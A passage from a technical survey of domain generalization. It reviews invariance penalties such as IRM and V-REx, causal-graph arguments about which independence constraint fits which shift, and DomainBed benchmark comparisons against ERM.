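Counting equations no longer works if φ can be any function, because φ can then treat some inputs differently from others. Rosenfeld and colleagues use this freedom to construct a predictor that looks invariant on the training data:

1. Draw a ball around the environmental averages of each class in each training domain, large enough to contain nearly all the examples.
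2. If z_e lies inside one of the balls, output the invariant features and set the rest to zero.
3. If z_e lies outside all of them, output every feature.
4. Apply the weights that ERM would learn for the full set of features.

With many features, nearly all Gaussian examples lie at about the same distance from their average, so a ball with a slightly larger radius contains almost all of them. For 100 environmental features with variance 1, this distance is about 10. By the paper's bound, balls of radius 14.1 miss at most four training examples in a million. On the examples inside the balls, the predictor is identical to the invariant one.

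Now suppose that the averages of a new domain lie at least 20 away from the centre of every ball. Practically all its examples then fall outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. A distance of 20 is not extreme, since two domains are typically about 28 apart if each average varies between domains with a standard deviation of 2. If the link between the environmental features and the label also reverses strongly enough, the error rate is above 97%.

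Increasing λ helps little. If a share s of the training data lies outside the balls, the predictor reduces the loss roughly in proportion to s, but its penalty is proportional to s². The penalty therefore outweighs the gain only when λ reaches the order of 1/s. A real dataset may contain no examples outside the balls, and then nothing in the data distinguishes this predictor from the invariant one.

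The theorem shows that a low loss and a low penalty guarantee nothing about domains far from the training ones. It does not show that training would find the predictor it constructs. A network would have to learn a sharp switch at the edge of the balls, and almost nothing in the data would lead it to do so. The same construction works against V-REx.

The linear threshold assumes Gaussian features and a linear f, because these make the log-odds linear. The non-linear result assumes only that features concentrate around their averages. Both results concern new domains whose environmental averages may lie anywhere. If new domains resemble the training ones, Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ERM to perform well too. Adding domains does not fix a penalty that enforces the wrong constraint, since the impossibility theorem of Kaur and colleagues holds for any number of training domains.

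### IRM and ERM with limited data

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2021) drops the assumption of unlimited data and compares how many examples IRM and ERM need. Its version of IRM allows the IRMv1 penalty to be as large as a small slack ε.

If P(Y | X) is the same in every domain, ERM and IRM approach the same predictor and need about the same number of examples. If the shortcut is an effect of the label, or shares a hidden cause with it, ERM stays wrong however much data it has. IRM gets within a distance proportional to √ε of the right weights, using a number of examples proportional to 1/ε². Halving the distance therefore takes sixteen times as many examples.

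This guarantee also requires many domains. For a linear model with d inputs, 2d domains are enough. For a polynomial of degree p, the required number grows like d^p. With ten inputs, that means 20 domains for a linear model and on the order of 1,000 for a cubic.

The experiments compared IRM and ERM on four versions of Colored MNIST, with two training domains and between 1,000 and 60,000 examples. The two methods performed similarly in the version where the link between colour and label came only from selecting which images to keep, which left P(Y | X) the same across domains. IRM did better in the other three, where ERM had a high error at every sample size. But when a hidden common cause produced the link, IRM's error was still 45%, compared with 70% for ERM and 50% for guessing.

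### New feature values and the information bottleneck

When people label photographs of animals, the label depends on the animal and not on the background, so the invariant features contain all the information the image holds about the label. In the Gaussian model and the original Colored MNIST, the environmental features add information about the label. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) argue in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that this difference decides whether IRM can help, and that in the photograph case even infinitely many domains may not be enough.

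Their example has an invariant feature x₁ that equals the label, 0 or 1, and a spurious feature x₂ that usually agrees with the label, more often in some domains than in others. The rule "predict 1 if x₁ + 0.8·x₂ is at least 0.9" is right for all four combinations of 0 and 1. It therefore makes no errors in any domain where the features take these values, and IRM with the error rate as its loss does not rule it out. But if x₂ is 3 in a new domain, perhaps because a colour is more intense, the rule predicts 1 for every image.

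What matters here is the set of values that each feature takes, its support. For linear classification with invariant features that separate the classes cleanly, Ahuja and colleagues prove the following:

- If the training domains cover all the values of both kinds of feature, ERM and IRM both succeed.
- If they cover the invariant features but not the spurious ones, both fail.
- If the invariant features can take new values, no algorithm can guarantee success.

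The last result holds because many boundaries separate the training classes equally well, and a new domain may contain examples that fall between those boundaries. Linear regression is easier in this respect because the training data can determine the slope exactly, and the same line then applies to new values.

For the middle case they add an information bottleneck, which selects the representation with the least information among those that predict well. If x₁ and x₂ agree 90% of the time, the two together contain about 1.47 bits of information and x₁ alone contains 1 bit. Both choices predict the label perfectly, so the bottleneck keeps x₁. In practice they penalise the variance of the model's output:

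Σₑ [ Rₑ(φ) + λ·gₑ² + γ·Var(φ) ]

where gₑ is the derivative from IRMv1 and γ is a second penalty weight. Setting λ to zero gives ERM with a bottleneck. The bottleneck alone can choose wrongly if a spurious feature is simpler than the invariant ones and predicts the label better, so they combine it with the IRM penalty. They prove that the combination works in the photograph case, provided the training domains cover the invariant features. It also works for linear regression where the spurious features add information, but there it again needs more than 2d domains.

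The table gives their test accuracies. Terra Incognita is the camera-trap collection, and COCO is another set of photographs.

| Dataset | ERM | ERM with bottleneck | IRM | IRM with bottleneck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colored MNIST, original | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Colored MNIST, link from selection | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Terra Incognita | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
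| COCO | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

The results on the two versions of Colored MNIST fit the theory well. On the photographs, the combination is less accurate than the bottleneck alone, which Ahuja and colleagues attribute to tuning.

They also varied the number of domains in small synthetic problems. In one problem, where the spurious features add information, every method had an error of about 48% with three training domains. With six, IRM's error fell to 14% and ERM's to 33%, though results varied widely between runs. In another, where the invariant features contain all the information, IRM's error was about 45% with either three or six domains. The combined method had no errors with three domains but an error of 43% with six, which the theory does not predict.

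### What a bottleneck can discard

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, object that a bottleneck can remove features needed in a new domain. Suppose either shape or fur texture is enough to recognise every animal in the training photographs and paintings. The smallest sufficient representation keeps only one. If it keeps texture, the model fails on sketches, which lack fur texture.

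They give two necessary conditions for success in every domain. The predictor must be the best possible one in each training domain, and the representation must retain all the information about the invariant features. Meeting both does not guarantee success, but being the best predictor in each training domain is enough if, for example, the representation is also fully invariant or the training domains cover every combination of invariant and environmental features. With only a few domains, nobody can verify these extra conditions. A penalty aimed at them narrows the set of candidate predictors but may exclude the good ones as well as the bad.

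An experiment on PACS supports the point about the bottleneck. When Vuong and colleagues raised the bottleneck's weight from 1 to 100, the default for the combined method, average accuracy fell from 88.1% to 75.8%. More than three quarters of that drop came from sketches, where accuracy fell from 82.6% to 44.1%. Accuracy on photographs barely changed.

Their method aligns features only among examples that receive the same predicted class probabilities, which avoids the conflict between marginal penalties and class proportions. It had a better average over five image collections than the penalties they compared it with. They state that it beat all the baselines on every dataset, but in their results for VLCS, for example, it reached 76.4% and DANN reached 78.6%.

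The conditions also apply only if the invariant features contain all the information about the label. On the original Colored MNIST, the shape predictor is not the best predictor in either training domain, so it fails the first necessary condition even though IRM is meant to find it.

### Domains as random draws

The results so far require a predictor to work under any change in the environmental features. A different line of theory treats the training domains as random draws from a family of domains. The number of draws needed to make a model reliable on the rest of the family then depends on the model's flexibility instead of the number of environmental features.

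Dwork (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, looks for a predictor with reasonably low error in every domain of the family, though not necessarily the lowest possible error in any of them. The number of domains required depends on the domain shattering dimension, a counterpart to the VC dimension. The VC dimension is a standard measure of the flexibility of a class of classifiers, defined as the largest number of points the class can label in every possible way. Dwork proves a tight relationship between the two dimensions, which implies that any class of predictors learnable from examples in the ordinary sense is also learnable from sampled domains.

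Two papers from September 2026 consider the number of examples in each domain. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives a requirement of a/K + b examples from each of K domains, where a and b are constants. In one of the paper's illustrations this is 921/K + 50, or 357 examples per domain for three domains and 142 for ten. Because b stays the same as K grows, adding domains would not make up for having very few examples in each.

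However, the proof wrongly assumes that one classifier trained on the pooled data fits the domains at least as well as separate classifiers trained on each, when the reverse is true. If two domains have opposite labels for the same inputs, the pooled classifier is wrong half the time however many examples there are, while the bound on its excess loss shrinks towards zero. The formula is therefore unproven for domains with conflicting labels, and the paper has no experiments that would support it independently.

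*Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026) bounds the gap between training loss and loss in new domains for models with a complexity penalty. One term of the bound shrinks as the data grow, but the proof makes it too small when there is more than one domain, because it scales up the deviation being bounded without scaling up the effect of replacing a domain. The other term, which this error does not affect, is proportional to the average distance between the training and test distributions, so extra training domains reduce it only if they are closer to the test domains. For losses between 0 and 1, the bound is uninformative once the average Jensen–Shannon distance exceeds about 0.35, out of a maximum of 0.83.

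### Model complexity as an explanation

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, use the same picture of randomly drawn domains to argue that invariance may not be the main reason why some methods do better than others. For K training domains with n examples each and a loss between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least 1 − 2δ

expected loss in a new domain ≤ training loss + 2C(Kn) + 2C(K) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2Kn)) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2K))

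Here C(m) is the Rademacher complexity of the model class, which measures how well its members can fit random labels on m examples. The terms that contain only K do not shrink when the domains get larger, so a model can overfit to its training domains even if each contains millions of images.

From this, Li and colleagues conjecture that most methods differ in how they trade training loss against complexity, whatever their designers intended. An invariance penalty would then help mainly by making the model simpler, which ordinary regularisation could also do. They report that complexity explains why methods' results on a standard benchmark seem erratic. In experiments with linear models on fixed features, the regularisation that worked best on new domains was stronger than the regularisation that worked best on the training domains. They recommend choosing its strength by holding out one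 whole training domain at a time.

The bound is too loose to show how many domains the penalties need. With δ = 0.05 and three domains, the last term alone is 2.35, although the loss cannot exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 1,660 domains. The bound on average loss can also be converted into one that holds for most individual domains, but that bound is larger still.

Complexity also cannot explain every failure. On Colored MNIST, colour is both simpler than shape and more predictive in training, so a preference for simple models does not remove it. Similarly, in Sagawa and colleagues' experiment with celebrity faces, a much stronger penalty on the weights lowered ERM's accuracy on the worst group. Li and colleagues' argument is about average performance on domains drawn from the same source as the training domains, and the Colored MNIST test domain is unlikely to be drawn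 from that source.

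## Why no fixed independence constraint fits every shift

Whether a penalty helps also depends on how the spurious attribute relates to the label. Kaur and colleagues distinguish four such relations and prove that no single independence constraint suits all four. Their proof uses causal graphs and d-separation, a set of rules for reading independences from a graph.

### Reading independences from a causal graph

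A causal graph has a node for every variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The arrows never form a loop. Two variables can be dependent only if an open path connects them, and a path may run along the arrows or against them. Whether a path is open depends on three patterns.

In a chain, U → W → V, U affects V through W. For example, infection causes fever and fever causes sweating, so infected people sweat more. If infection affects sweating only through fever, then among people with the same temperature, the infected sweat no more than the rest.

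In a fork, U ← W → V, W is a common cause of U and V. For example, hot weather increases both ice-cream sales and sunburns, so the two rise and fall together. Among days with the same weather, they are unrelated.

In a collider, U → W ← V, U and V are independent but can become dependent once we condition on W. Suppose that 10% of people have an infection and 10% have a fracture, independently, and that a clinic admits everyone with either. Among admitted patients, only 10% of those with an infection have a fracture, but all of those without an infection do.

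So conditioning on the middle variable closes a chain or fork but opens a collider. Conditioning on an effect of a collider also opens it, as *Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025) explains. In the example, conditioning on whether someone received a bill from the clinic would open the collider, because only admitted patients receive one.

Two variables are d-separated, given a set of known variables, if that set closes every path between them. Under the usual assumption that the graph describes the data correctly, d-separated variables are independent given that set. *On the Logic of Causal Models* (2013) shows that the rules are sound and complete, meaning that every independence they give is valid and no other rules could derive more from the graph. An open path does not guarantee dependence, because effects can cancel out. Below, a constraint "fails" if the graph does not guarantee it and typical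 data violate it.

### Four relations between label and attribute

Kaur and colleagues write X_c for the causal features, the unobserved properties of an input X that cause its label Y. Their graph has the arrows X_c → Y, X_c → X ← A and E → A, where A is the spurious attribute and E is the domain. The path through X is closed because X is a collider, so any dependence between X_c and A must come from a path through Y.

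An *independent* attribute has no such path. For example, hospitals stain tissue slides differently, which changes the colours in the image but is unrelated to whether the tissue contains a tumour. The causal features are then independent of the attribute, both overall and within each class.

An attribute is *causal* when the label produces it (Y → A). In Waterbirds, the creators chose each background according to the type of bird. Colored MNIST has the same structure, and the chain X_c → Y → A makes shape and colour dependent, so they match in 70% of images in the first training domain. Conditioning on the label blocks the chain and makes them independent. Among images with label 1, 90% are red whatever their shape.

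A *confounded* attribute shares a common cause C with the label, which gives the path X_c → Y ← C → A. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, describe product reviews that readers can mark as helpful. Book reviews may be more positive than clothing reviews and also receive more helpful votes, so the type of product links tone to helpfulness. To simplify, suppose half of all reviews are about books and half about clothing, and half of each kind are detailed. Readers mark a review as helpful if it is detailed or about a book. All book reviews are positive and all clothing reviews are negative.

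Half of the detailed reviews are positive, and so are half of the brief ones, because the label is a collider and the path through it is closed. Among helpful reviews, half of the detailed ones are positive but all of the brief ones are, since a brief review can only be helpful if it is about a book. Conditioning on the label therefore makes length and sentiment dependent.

Data collection links a *selected* attribute to the label, Y → S ← A, where S records whether an example entered the dataset. Veitch and colleagues give the example of a collection restricted to films with at least 100 reviews, which only excellent horror films might reach. Suppose that a good script leads to a high rating 80% of the time and a weak script 20%, that half of the films of each kind are horror and half are romantic comedies, and that the collection leaves out horror films with low ratings. In the collection,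 44% of films with good scripts are horror, but only 17% of films with weak scripts are. Every example in the data has S = 1, so the path through the collider S is always open. Conditioning on the rating closes the path at Y. Half of the highly rated films are horror whatever the script, and none of the low-rated films are.

| Relation | Path through the label | Causal features independent of A | Causal features independent of A within each class | Label independent of A given the causal features |
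| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | None | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Causal | X_c → Y → A | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Confounded | X_c → Y ← C → A | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Selected | X_c → Y → S ← A, with S known | Fails | Holds | Fails |

Kaur and colleagues derive the two constraints on the causal features. The last column applies the same rules to predictor invariance, with the attribute in place of the domain. It assumes that the causal features do not fully determine the label, because if they did, this constraint would always hold.

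The causal features may differ between domains, for example if one hospital treats more women. They are then correlated with the attribute through the domain, so a penalty has to compare features within each domain. The constraints that remain valid follow the same pattern as in the table.

### From the table to the theorem

No single independence constraint is valid for all four relations (Theorem 3.1). So for any algorithm that enforces one fixed constraint, there is a causal graph and a training dataset for which the learned predictor is not risk-invariant, meaning that its loss changes when the link between attribute and label changes. This is true even with only one attribute (Corollary 3.2).

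The first part follows from the table, since neither constraint on the causal features holds in every row. To explain why a predictor then fails, Kaur and colleagues argue that a risk-invariant predictor must satisfy every constraint that the causal features satisfy. Otherwise, its output depends on the attribute, and changing how the attribute relates to the label should change the loss.

This step is slightly too strong as stated. In Colored MNIST, consider a model that always predicts the label suggested by the shape, assigning it a probability of 85% on red images and 62% on green ones. Shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time for either colour, so the model is overconfident on red images and underconfident on green ones. Its cross-entropy loss is about 0.60 on both, so the loss does not change with the relationship between colour and label, even though the predictions depend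 on colour. The practical conclusion still holds, because a model that always used 75% would have a lower loss of 0.56. The best predictor based on the causal features generally violates the wrong constraint, so a strict penalty rules it out.

Enforcing both constraints at once does not help either. Suppose the label has two values and is correlated with colour. If colour makes no difference to the features within either class, the feature distributions of red and green images are mixtures of the same two class distributions in different proportions. These mixtures can be the same only if the two classes have the same feature distribution, in which case the features are useless for predicting the label.

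A dataset can also contain several attributes with different relations to the label, such as a background chosen to suit the bird and weather that is independent of the bird. Kaur and colleagues' algorithm, CACM, therefore uses a description of how the data arose to select a constraint for each attribute.

### The earlier result for a single attribute

Veitch and colleagues had already shown that the right constraint for a single attribute depends on the causal structure. They start from what should happen to an individual example. Replacing the name of a comedy actor with that of a romance actor, for instance, should not change the rating that a model predicts from a film review. If X(a) is the input that we would have seen had the attribute been a, a predictor f is counterfactually invariant when

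f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)) for all values a and a′

Nobody observes both versions of the same naturally written review, so this condition is impossible to check directly. Veitch and colleagues derive independences that any such predictor must satisfy:

- If the label causes the input, the prediction is independent of the attribute within each class.
- If the input causes the label and the link to the attribute comes only from confounding, the prediction is independent of the attribute overall.
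- If the input causes the label and the link comes only from selection, the prediction is independent of the attribute within each class. This case also requires that the part of the input affected by the attribute adds no information about the label once the attribute and the rest of the input are known.

They tested this with BERT, a pretrained language model, using marginal and class-conditional MMD penalties. In one experiment, the model predicted the scores of product reviews, and small changes to the words "the" and "a" served as the spurious attribute. The score causes the text, so the class-conditional penalty should be the right one. With this penalty, reversing the changes altered 1.4% of the predicted labels, compared with 2.8% at best with the marginal penalty. A marginal penalty strong enough to help also reduced accuracy.

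In another experiment, the model predicted whether a reviewed product was tagged as clothing, and the attribute was the review's sentiment. The marginal penalty made the model *more* sensitive to swapped adjectives. When the model instead predicted helpful votes, which readers cast because of the text, the marginal penalty gave the more robust predictions. Veitch and colleagues created these correlations themselves, by selecting reviews or adjusting the number of votes that counted as helpful, so they knew in advance which penalty should work. The experiments support the theory but do not show that anyone could identify the structure of an unfamiliar dataset.

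### Limits of the theorem

In an appendix, Kaur and colleagues reverse the arrow between X_c and Y, so that the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. The label is then never a collider between the features and the attribute, so a fixed constraint of independence within each class is valid for all four relations, and therefore for every shift in this family. The theorem depends on also allowing cases where features cause the label and a common cause links the label to the attribute.

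The causal direction is not always obvious. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, consider many benchmark tasks to be anti-causal, meaning that the label causes the input. By contrast, Ahuja and colleagues, in their work on the information bottleneck, treat photograph labels as the result of what people see in the image.

The theorem is also limited to independence constraints. Wang and Veitch show that data augmentation (training on altered copies of the inputs) can work under every causal structure they consider. The copies must cover all possible values of the spurious factors without changing anything relevant to the label, and the model must give the same output for every copy of an input. This requires a different kind of outside knowledge, about which changes preserve the label. Changing the brightness of a retinal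 photograph leaves the diagnosis the same, but changing a bird's colour may make it look like another species.

Even the right constraint is necessary but not sufficient, because it cannot remove the influence of attributes that nobody recorded and can miss an influence on individual examples. Suppose a classifier labels men as ill if a portable scanner took their scan and as healthy otherwise, and does the opposite for women. If half of the patients on each scanner are women, its predictions are independent of the scanner, yet using the other scanner would change the prediction for every patient. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that no set of independences limits how often predictions would change in this way.

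The selected relation needs an additional assumption because Kaur and colleagues require P(Y | X_c) to be the same everywhere, and selection can change it. In the film collection, 89% of films with good scripts and 33% of those with weak scripts have high ratings, compared with 80% and 20% among all films. Kaur and colleagues therefore assume either that the causal features completely determine the label or that the noise in the label is unrelated to whatever drives the selection.

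### Domain labels and IRM's condition

Most invariance penalties compare domains and do not use a recorded attribute. Veitch and colleagues warn against equating domains with attributes. In their example, the attribute might be a review's sentiment and the domain the website it came from, and there is no reason for predictions to be counterfactually invariant to the website.

The difference matters for IRM, whose full condition is a form of Y ⟂ E | φ(X). Kaur and colleagues list IRM among the methods that use a fixed constraint, but they do not derive whether the causal features satisfy its condition. In their graph, the domain affects the attribute and may be correlated with the causal features. The path Y → A ← E for a causal attribute and the path Y ← C → A ← E for a confounded one are both closed at A. Conditioning on X_c closes any path through the causal features. The causal features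 therefore satisfy IRM's condition for independent, causal and confounded attributes, and for selected ones under the additional assumption. This is expected, because Kaur and colleagues include a stable P(Y | X_c) in their definition of the problem. Their theorem is therefore no reason to reject IRM's condition when E is the domain label.

In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) explain how the condition can exclude spurious features. If the representation contains a feature that both the label and the domain affect, conditioning on this collider makes the label and domain dependent, which violates the condition. But they prove that a representation can satisfy the condition with only some of the causal features. Suppose that blood pressure and smoking both cause a disease and a model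 uses only blood pressure. If 30% of patients smoke in every training hospital, whatever their blood pressure, the model's predictions can be equally reliable in all of them. They would be wrong in a hospital where 80% smoke.

Under selection, a representation that contains both the causal features and the spurious attribute A satisfies IRM's condition, because conditioning on A closes the path Y → S ← A ← E. This agrees with the experiment by Ahuja, Wang and colleagues in which IRM and ERM performed similarly on a version of Colored MNIST where selection linked colour to the label.

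The situation is different if the common cause itself varies between domains. Wang and Veitch find three families of causal structure in this case. In the *anti-causal* family, the label causes the relevant part of the input. An example is detecting eye disease in photographs from different clinics, where staff may be more likely to leave the light on for patients with poor eyesight. In the *confounded-outcome* family, the input causes the label and the common cause also affects the label directly, as when predicting helpful votes for reviews of different products. In the *confounded-descendant* family, the common cause affects the label only through the label's causes. Their example is predicting a disease in hospitals with different patient populations, using medical tests that reflect both its causes and its effects.

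They prove which constraint the ideal features satisfy in each family. The rules of d-separation also show that the other two constraints generally fail:

| Family | Marginal invariance | Class-conditional invariance | Predictor invariance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anti-causal | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Confounded outcome | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Confounded descendant | Fails | Fails | Holds |

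No single constraint is right in every case for domain labels either. IRM is justified for the confounded-descendant family. In the anti-causal family, no single classifier is best in every domain if the class proportions differ between domains. Weighting each example by P₀(Y)/Pₑ(Y), where P₀ is a fixed set of class proportions and Pₑ is the proportions in domain e, corrects for this difference. Wang and Veitch report that people who use IRM often balance the classes this way without documenting it. In the confounded-outcome family, the common cause can change the relationship between the causal features and the label in any way, so there may be no predictor that works in every domain.

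Wang and Veitch classify Colored MNIST as anti-causal, although its labels come from the digit shapes. With equal class frequencies, the classification makes little difference because shape satisfies all three constraints. But IRM failed when Wang and Veitch varied the class frequencies between domains in a simplified version of the dataset.

### Choosing the constraint from the data alone

Theorem 3.1 applies only to methods that fix their constraint in advance, so it does not rule out a method that chooses its constraint after examining the data. A stronger claim is that no penalty chosen without outside knowledge can remove all spurious correlations, because different data-generating processes can produce the same data.

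*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves this for data without domain labels. Its example has two binary features, x₁ and x₂, and two domains of equal size. The table shows how often each feature matches the label in each domain.

| Process | Cause of the label | x₁ matches the label | x₂ matches the label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | x₁ | 75% and 75% | 80% and 90% |
| Second | x₂ | 80% and 70% | 85% and 85% |

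After pooling, x₁ matches the label in 75% of cases and x₂ in 85% under either process, and every combination of features and label has the same frequency in both. Any method that uses only the pooled data will therefore learn the same model from either process, although the feature it should rely on differs between them. Lin and colleagues prove that such an alternative process exists for any pooled distribution of this general kind.

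They confirmed the problem on images with EIIL, a method that tries to infer the domains from the errors of an ordinary model. EIIL reached 67.2% test accuracy on Colored MNIST but only 17.8% on a version where colour caused the label and shape was spurious. IRM, which had the true domain labels, reached 66.4% and 84.7%. Domain labels are a form of outside knowledge, and they were enough here, but they would not have been if each feature had matched the label equally often in both domains, because the two processes would then produce the same data within each domain as well.

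For data with domain labels and recorded attributes, Kaur and colleagues consider whether the data can reveal the relation between attribute and label. Statistical tests can show whether an attribute is independent of the label. If it is not, identifying the relation is possible under special conditions: the causal features are unrelated to the domain, every attribute is recorded, and all the attributes correlated with the label have the same relation to it. The procedure is as follows:

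1. If the label is independent of the domain given the attribute, the relation is selected.
2. If not, but the input is independent of the domain given the attribute and the label, the relation is causal.
3. If neither independence holds, the relation is confounded.

These tests work because conditioning on the attribute closes the path Y → S ← A ← E but opens Y → A ← E. If the causal features X_c are correlated with the domain, however, they connect it to both the label and the input. Neither independence then holds for any of the three relations, so the procedure would classify every attribute as confounded. Kaur and colleagues conclude that observed data cannot distinguish the three relations in this more general graph and that a person has to specify which one holds.

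Causal and selected attributes require the same constraint, so someone choosing a constraint only needs to know whether the attribute is confounded. A direct test would check whether the causal features are independent of the attribute, overall and within each class, but the causal features are unobserved. Although the two tests above fail, another method might still work, especially one that makes stronger assumptions.

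Behnam and Wang (2026) propose such a method in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*. During training, the method measures how strongly the current representation violates marginal, class-conditional and predictor invariance, and gives most weight to the constraint with the smallest violation. The idea is that useful features can satisfy the right constraint but not the wrong ones. Behnam and Wang assume that the data come from one of three causal structures, similar to those of Wang and Veitch, and that the training domains differ enough to distinguish them. On simulated data that met these assumptions, the method identified the right structure in at least 95% of runs with 5,000 examples. On data simulated from published causal networks, it did so in 75% to 95% of runs.

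The results on images are less convincing. On Colored MNIST, the method chose class-conditional invariance in 92% of runs, but a representation based only on shape would satisfy all three constraints, so it would give no reason to prefer one. Test accuracy was 45.2%, higher than the baselines but below the 50% expected from guessing. The penalty weight was also set using test-domain accuracy.

On PACS, the constraint the method selected depended on which domain Behnam and Wang held out for testing. It selected class-conditional invariance when they held out art paintings or sketches, and predictor invariance when they held out photographs or cartoons. In all four cases, a statistical test rejected even the constraint with the smallest violation, so they describe the selected structure only as the closest of the three.

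## What happens when all methods are tested under one protocol

The inventors of these penalties mostly tested them on different datasets, with different networks and different ways of choosing settings. A higher score could therefore come from a better penalty, a larger network or more careful tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz removed these differences with DomainBed, a testbed that trains and evaluates every method the same way. They concluded that no method beat ERM by more than one percentage point on average.

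### The DomainBed protocol

The first release contains 14 methods. Eight of them are ERM, GroupDRO, CORAL, MMD, DANN, CDANN, IRM and V-REx. The other six use different strategies, such as blending images from several domains or randomising their style. There are seven datasets:

| Dataset | Domains | Classes | Images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colored MNIST | 3 strengths of the link between colour and label | 2 | 70,000 |
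| Rotated MNIST | 6 angles of rotation | 10 | 70,000 |
| VLCS | 4 collections of photographs | 5 | 10,729 |
| PACS | Art, cartoons, photographs, sketches | 7 | 9,991 |
| OfficeHome | Art, clip art, product pictures, photographs | 65 | 15,588 |
| Terra Incognita | 4 camera-trap locations | 10 | 24,788 |
| DomainNet | 6 styles, from photographs to quick drawings | 345 | 586,575 |

Each domain serves once as the test domain, while the others provide the training data. For the two MNIST datasets, the methods train a small network from scratch. For the rest, they fine-tune a ResNet-50, a standard image network that has already learned to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a very large labelled collection. The procedure for one method and one test domain is as follows:

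1. Split the data from every domain into a large part (80%) and a small part (20%).
2. Draw 20 random combinations of settings, including the learning rate, batch size and penalty weight, and train a model with each on the large parts of the training domains.
3. Choose one of the 20 models with a model selection rule, which may use only the small parts.
4. Measure the chosen model's accuracy on the large part of the test domain.

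Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole study three times with new random choices each time, so their error bars include variation from the hyperparameter search as well as from a single training run.

### Results on the seven datasets

The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with standard errors, for models selected for the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training domains.

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | DANN | MMD | IRM | V-REx |
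| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 ± 0.1 | 51.5 ± 0.1 | 51.5 ± 0.3 | 51.5 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.1 | 51.8 ± 0.1 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 98.0 ± 0.1 | 97.8 ± 0.1 | 97.9 ± 0.0 | 97.7 ± 0.1 | 97.9 ± 0.1 |
| VLCS | 77.5 ± 0.4 | 78.8 ± 0.6 | 78.6 ± 0.4 | 77.5 ± 0.9 | 78.5 ± 0.5 | 78.3 ± 0.2 |
| PACS | 85.5 ± 0.2 | 86.2 ± 0.3 | 83.6 ± 0.4 | 84.6 ± 0.5 | 83.5 ± 0.8 | 84.9 ± 0.6 |
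| OfficeHome | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 68.7 ± 0.3 | 65.9 ± 0.6 | 66.3 ± 0.1 | 64.3 ± 2.2 | 66.4 ± 0.6 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 ± 1.8 | 47.6 ± 1.0 | 46.7 ± 0.5 | 42.2 ± 1.6 | 47.6 ± 0.8 | 46.4 ± 0.6 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 ± 0.1 | 41.5 ± 0.1 | 38.3 ± 0.1 | 23.4 ± 9.5 | 33.9 ± 2.8 | 33.6 ± 2.9 |
| Average | 66.6 | 67.5 | 66.1 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 |

CORAL has or shares the highest accuracy among these six methods on every dataset except Colored MNIST. Among all 14 methods, it leads on VLCS, OfficeHome and DomainNet. SagNet, which randomises image style, leads on PACS and Terra Incognita. ARM, which adapts to each batch of test images, leads on the two MNIST datasets.

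Many of these leads are smaller than the error bars. On VLCS, for example, CORAL, DANN and IRM are within 0.3 points of each other, with standard errors of 0.4 to 0.6. CORAL's 2.2-point lead over ERM on OfficeHome is about five times its standard error, which would be convincing if it were the only comparison. But there are 91 comparisons with ERM, from 13 competitors on seven datasets, and a few should look large by chance. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that none of the improvements over ERM was statistically significant.

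The averages also depend heavily on DomainNet. Without it, DANN, IRM and V-REx would all be within 0.3 points of ERM. MMD's standard error on DomainNet was 9.5, so its three repetitions gave very different results. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) later reran ten methods in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*. They divided MMD's range of penalty weights by ten, because otherwise the training loss did not decrease, and trained for 15,000 steps on DomainNet instead of 5,000. MMD then matched ERM's accuracy of 39.3%, and IRM reached 39.1%. Yu, Zhang and colleagues started from different pretrained weights, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that the low DomainNet scores came largely from unsuitable settings and short training.

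ERM did better than the earlier literature had suggested. Its accuracy was higher than the best published result on Rotated MNIST, VLCS and OfficeHome, though lower on PACS. One reason is that some earlier papers used ResNet-18, a smaller network than ResNet-50. Switching from ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 lowered ERM's average over seven datasets from 66.6% to 62.8%, a drop about four times as large as CORAL's lead over ERM.

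### How the selection rule changes the result

Without data from the test domain, it is not obvious how to choose among the 20 models. DomainBed offers three rules:

- *Training-domain validation* selects the model with the highest accuracy on the held-out parts of the training domains. It assumes that the test domain resembles them.
- *Leave-one-domain-out validation* trains an extra model for each training domain, leaving that domain out, and measures its accuracy there. The settings with the best average accuracy are then used to train on all the training domains. This assumes that the training and test domains are draws from the same family.
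- *Test-domain validation* selects the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call it an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to compare methods.

Training-domain validation tends to select settings at which the penalty has little effect, because a penalty that removes a useful shortcut lowers accuracy in the training domains. Suppose that a search on Colored MNIST finds one model that uses only shape and another that uses only colour. The colour model is more accurate on held-out training data (85% against 75%), so validation selects it, but it then fails in the test domain, where the link between colour and label is reversed.

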